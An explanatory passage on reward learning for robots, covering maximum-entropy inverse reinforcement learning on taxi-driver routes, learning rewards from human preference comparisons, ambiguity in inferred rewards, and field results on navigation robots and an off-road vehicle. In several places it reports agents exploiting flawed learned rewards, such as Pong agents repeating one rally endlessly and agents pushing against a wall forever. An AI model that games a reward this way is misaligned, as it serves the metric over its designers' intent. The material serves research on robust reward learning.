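The method also assumes that Alice's reward produces the behavior she wants on the training map. If the reward already fails there, like the one that kept an agent at the water in Hungry Thirsty, the robot treats the resulting behavior as what she wanted. And the experiments used linear rewards on small grids, where the robot can solve a planning problem for each candidate reward.

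### Costs learned from taxi drivers

Z(w) is hard to compute because it requires planning separately for every reward Alice could have written. One shortcut is to use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. We suppose the robot has watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that Alice's written reward produces, and infer the reward she intended from them.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks they recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route f by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and gave it the probability

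P(route | θ) = exp( θ·f ) / Z(θ)

θ holds the weights to learn, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a route 2.7 times as likely. Many distributions over routes would match the drivers' average counts. This one has the maximum entropy, which means it adds no preferences beyond those counts.

An earlier kind of model assigned probabilities at each junction instead. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, that model gives those two 25 per cent each and the third 50 per cent, although the driver has no reason to favour the third.

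The program learns θ by comparing the drivers' counts with the model's. If drivers average 0.5 hard left turns per trip and the model's average is 1.2, the program lowers the weight for hard left turns. On a road network, where a given turn always leads to the same street, this fitting problem is convex, so it has no bad local optima.

Ziebart and colleagues then gave the model the start and end of 7,403 new trips. Its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's, compared with 77.7 per cent for the junction model and 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. The gain over the junction model is small but statistically significant.

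### Rewards from comparisons

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network assigns a reward to each step of a clip, and R is the sum. The model assumes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) )

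If A totals 2 and B totals 1, a person should prefer A 73 per cent of the time. The program adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as likely as possible, while an agent trains on the current reward and supplies new clips.

In simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though each human result came from a single run. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on the learned reward did better than a similar algorithm trained on the true one. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes a car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. People preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, so the learned reward gave credit for partial progress.

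The comparisons have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, some agents in the table-tennis game Pong learned how to avoid losing points but not how to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

### What the data cannot settle

A reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, so it is consistent with anything a driver does. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed for this reason.

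*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which ambiguities about the reward remain even with unlimited data. Under the usual models of an expert who sometimes errs, demonstrations can't distinguish two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. They also give no information about the reward in places the expert can't reach, so demonstrations on a map without lava can't show how lava should be rewarded.

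Comparisons of complete runs leave the same ambiguity in the reward, except that the potential must be equal at all starting states. Comparisons of fragments of any length could in principle determine the reward for every possible move, but only if people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

A leftover potential is harmless on the original map because it doesn't change the optimal policies. On a changed map, whether it is harmless depends on how the program stores the reward. Suppose the true reward is −1 per move, and the learned reward adds the change in a potential equal to minus the number of moves left. A move towards the goal then earns −1 + 1 = 0, and a move away earns −2. If the program stores rewards by cell and action, it records 0 for "right" in some cell X. If someone then builds a wall to the right of X, pushing against it still earns 0 per step, while the first step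 of the detour earns −2, so the optimal policy is to push against the wall forever.

If the program stores rewards by the cells before and after a move, pushing earns −1 and the detour remains optimal. But the potential still draws the agent towards the wall, much as straight-line distance would.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows how easily the first kind of reward can arise. If people judge clips by how far each move falls short of the best one, the usual fitting method learns the optimal advantage, which equals the true reward shaped with the ideal potential V*. This learned reward encodes which actions were best on the old map.

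Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two parts by learning

f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function h absorbs the potential, and the designer keeps only g, which depends on the state alone. If the true reward also depends only on the state and moves are deterministic, g equals the true reward plus a constant. When Fu and colleagues moved the walls of a maze, only rewards that depended on the state alone still led the agent to the goal. The constant can matter if reaching the goal ends the episode. For example, adding 2 to a step cost of −1 would give the agent a reward of +1 for every step it stayed away from the goal.

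Demonstrations on more maps also help. An expert who goes around the red terrain once tells the robot more about it than any number of trips on maps without it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses where the expert performs next. It first tries each available environment in turn, then picks the one that should reveal most about the uncertain parts of the reward. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than those it was compared with, but it assumes the reward is linear in known features.

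If no more demonstrations are available, the program has to choose among the rewards that fit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that some methods pick one arbitrarily, while others minimise the average loss over a prior. It also shows that the most popular prior is biased.

### Learned rewards on real robots

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward from a robot's camera images. People answer five yes-or-no questions about a recorded view, such as whether the robot can turn left or is in danger. The program uses the answers to rank possible speeds and turns, and trains a network to reproduce the ranking. The table shows the percentage of ten real runs that reached the goal without a collision. IQL and TD3-BC are algorithms that learn from recorded data, and DWA is a classical planner.

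| Method | Crosswalk | Low light | Glass hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, hand-written reward | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| IQL, learned reward | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| TD3-BC, hand-written reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TD3-BC, learned reward | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| DWA alone | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| DWA with learned reward | 70 | 70 | 40 |

The learned reward helped both learning algorithms, but TD3-BC still mostly failed in two of the three places. Outdoors, the classical planner did about as well without a learned reward. In the hallway, the methods without the learned reward relied on a laser scanner, which can miss glass, so some of the performance gap there comes from the sensor. The robot with the learned reward sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view.

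Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) encountered a real version of the lava problem in *TravSUITE*. They used maximum-entropy learning to infer terrain costs for a full-sized off-road vehicle from about four hours of expert driving. The training data had no traffic cones, and when cones blocked a trail, the vehicle assigned the cones too low a cost and planned a path through them.

The remedy resembles the worst-case rule. The network predicts a range of costs for each patch of ground, and the cautious version plans with the average of the worst part of that range. If a patch costs 1 with 80 per cent probability and 10 otherwise, its average cost is 2.8, but the average of the worst fifth is 10. With this rule, the vehicle drove around the cones. On a 1.4-kilometre course, collisions fell from two to none and average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 metres per second. There were too few collisions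 to show how much safer the rule is. The vehicle accepts more risk at low speeds to limit over-caution.

Müller and Kudenko used a vision-language model instead of a person to compare pictures. *CoRe* (2026) uses such a model to compare videos, because a single image may not show enough of the behaviour. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) gets most of its comparisons from a model and uses a more reliable judge only for selected cases. The last two methods were not designed specifically for navigation.

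### Whether the local optima disappear

A learned reward can remove local optima on the map where people supplied the data, but it can create others where data is scarce. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The agent that learns alongside the reward soon stays inside, so the reward network is trained on few clips of the outer room and can assign high values there by mistake.

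The first agent does well anyway. But when McKinney and colleagues froze the learned reward and computed the best policy for it from scratch, many of the new policies had a true return near zero. A false peak in the learned reward is a misspecified optimum if it is the highest point, and even a lower one can be a local optimum that traps an agent starting nearby.

Training the first agent for longer can make this worse. In a simulated running task, the extra training improved that agent but harmed later agents trained on the frozen reward. McKinney and colleagues suggest that nearly all the clips then showed good running, so the reward gave poor guidance to an untrained agent. Seneviratne and colleagues deliberately added about 100 short recordings of a robot heading for trouble.

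Combining a learned reward with a hand-written distance term can also bring back local optima. Triest and colleagues' planner adds the straight-line distance to the goal to the learned costs. One version of the network gave a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view, and the next waypoint was directly beyond it. The vehicle drove into a cul-de-sac, and a person had to take over.

In the two-room example, averaging five reward networks lowered the false peaks, because the networks rarely had the same error in the same place. Every new policy then did at least as well as the agent that had learned alongside the reward.
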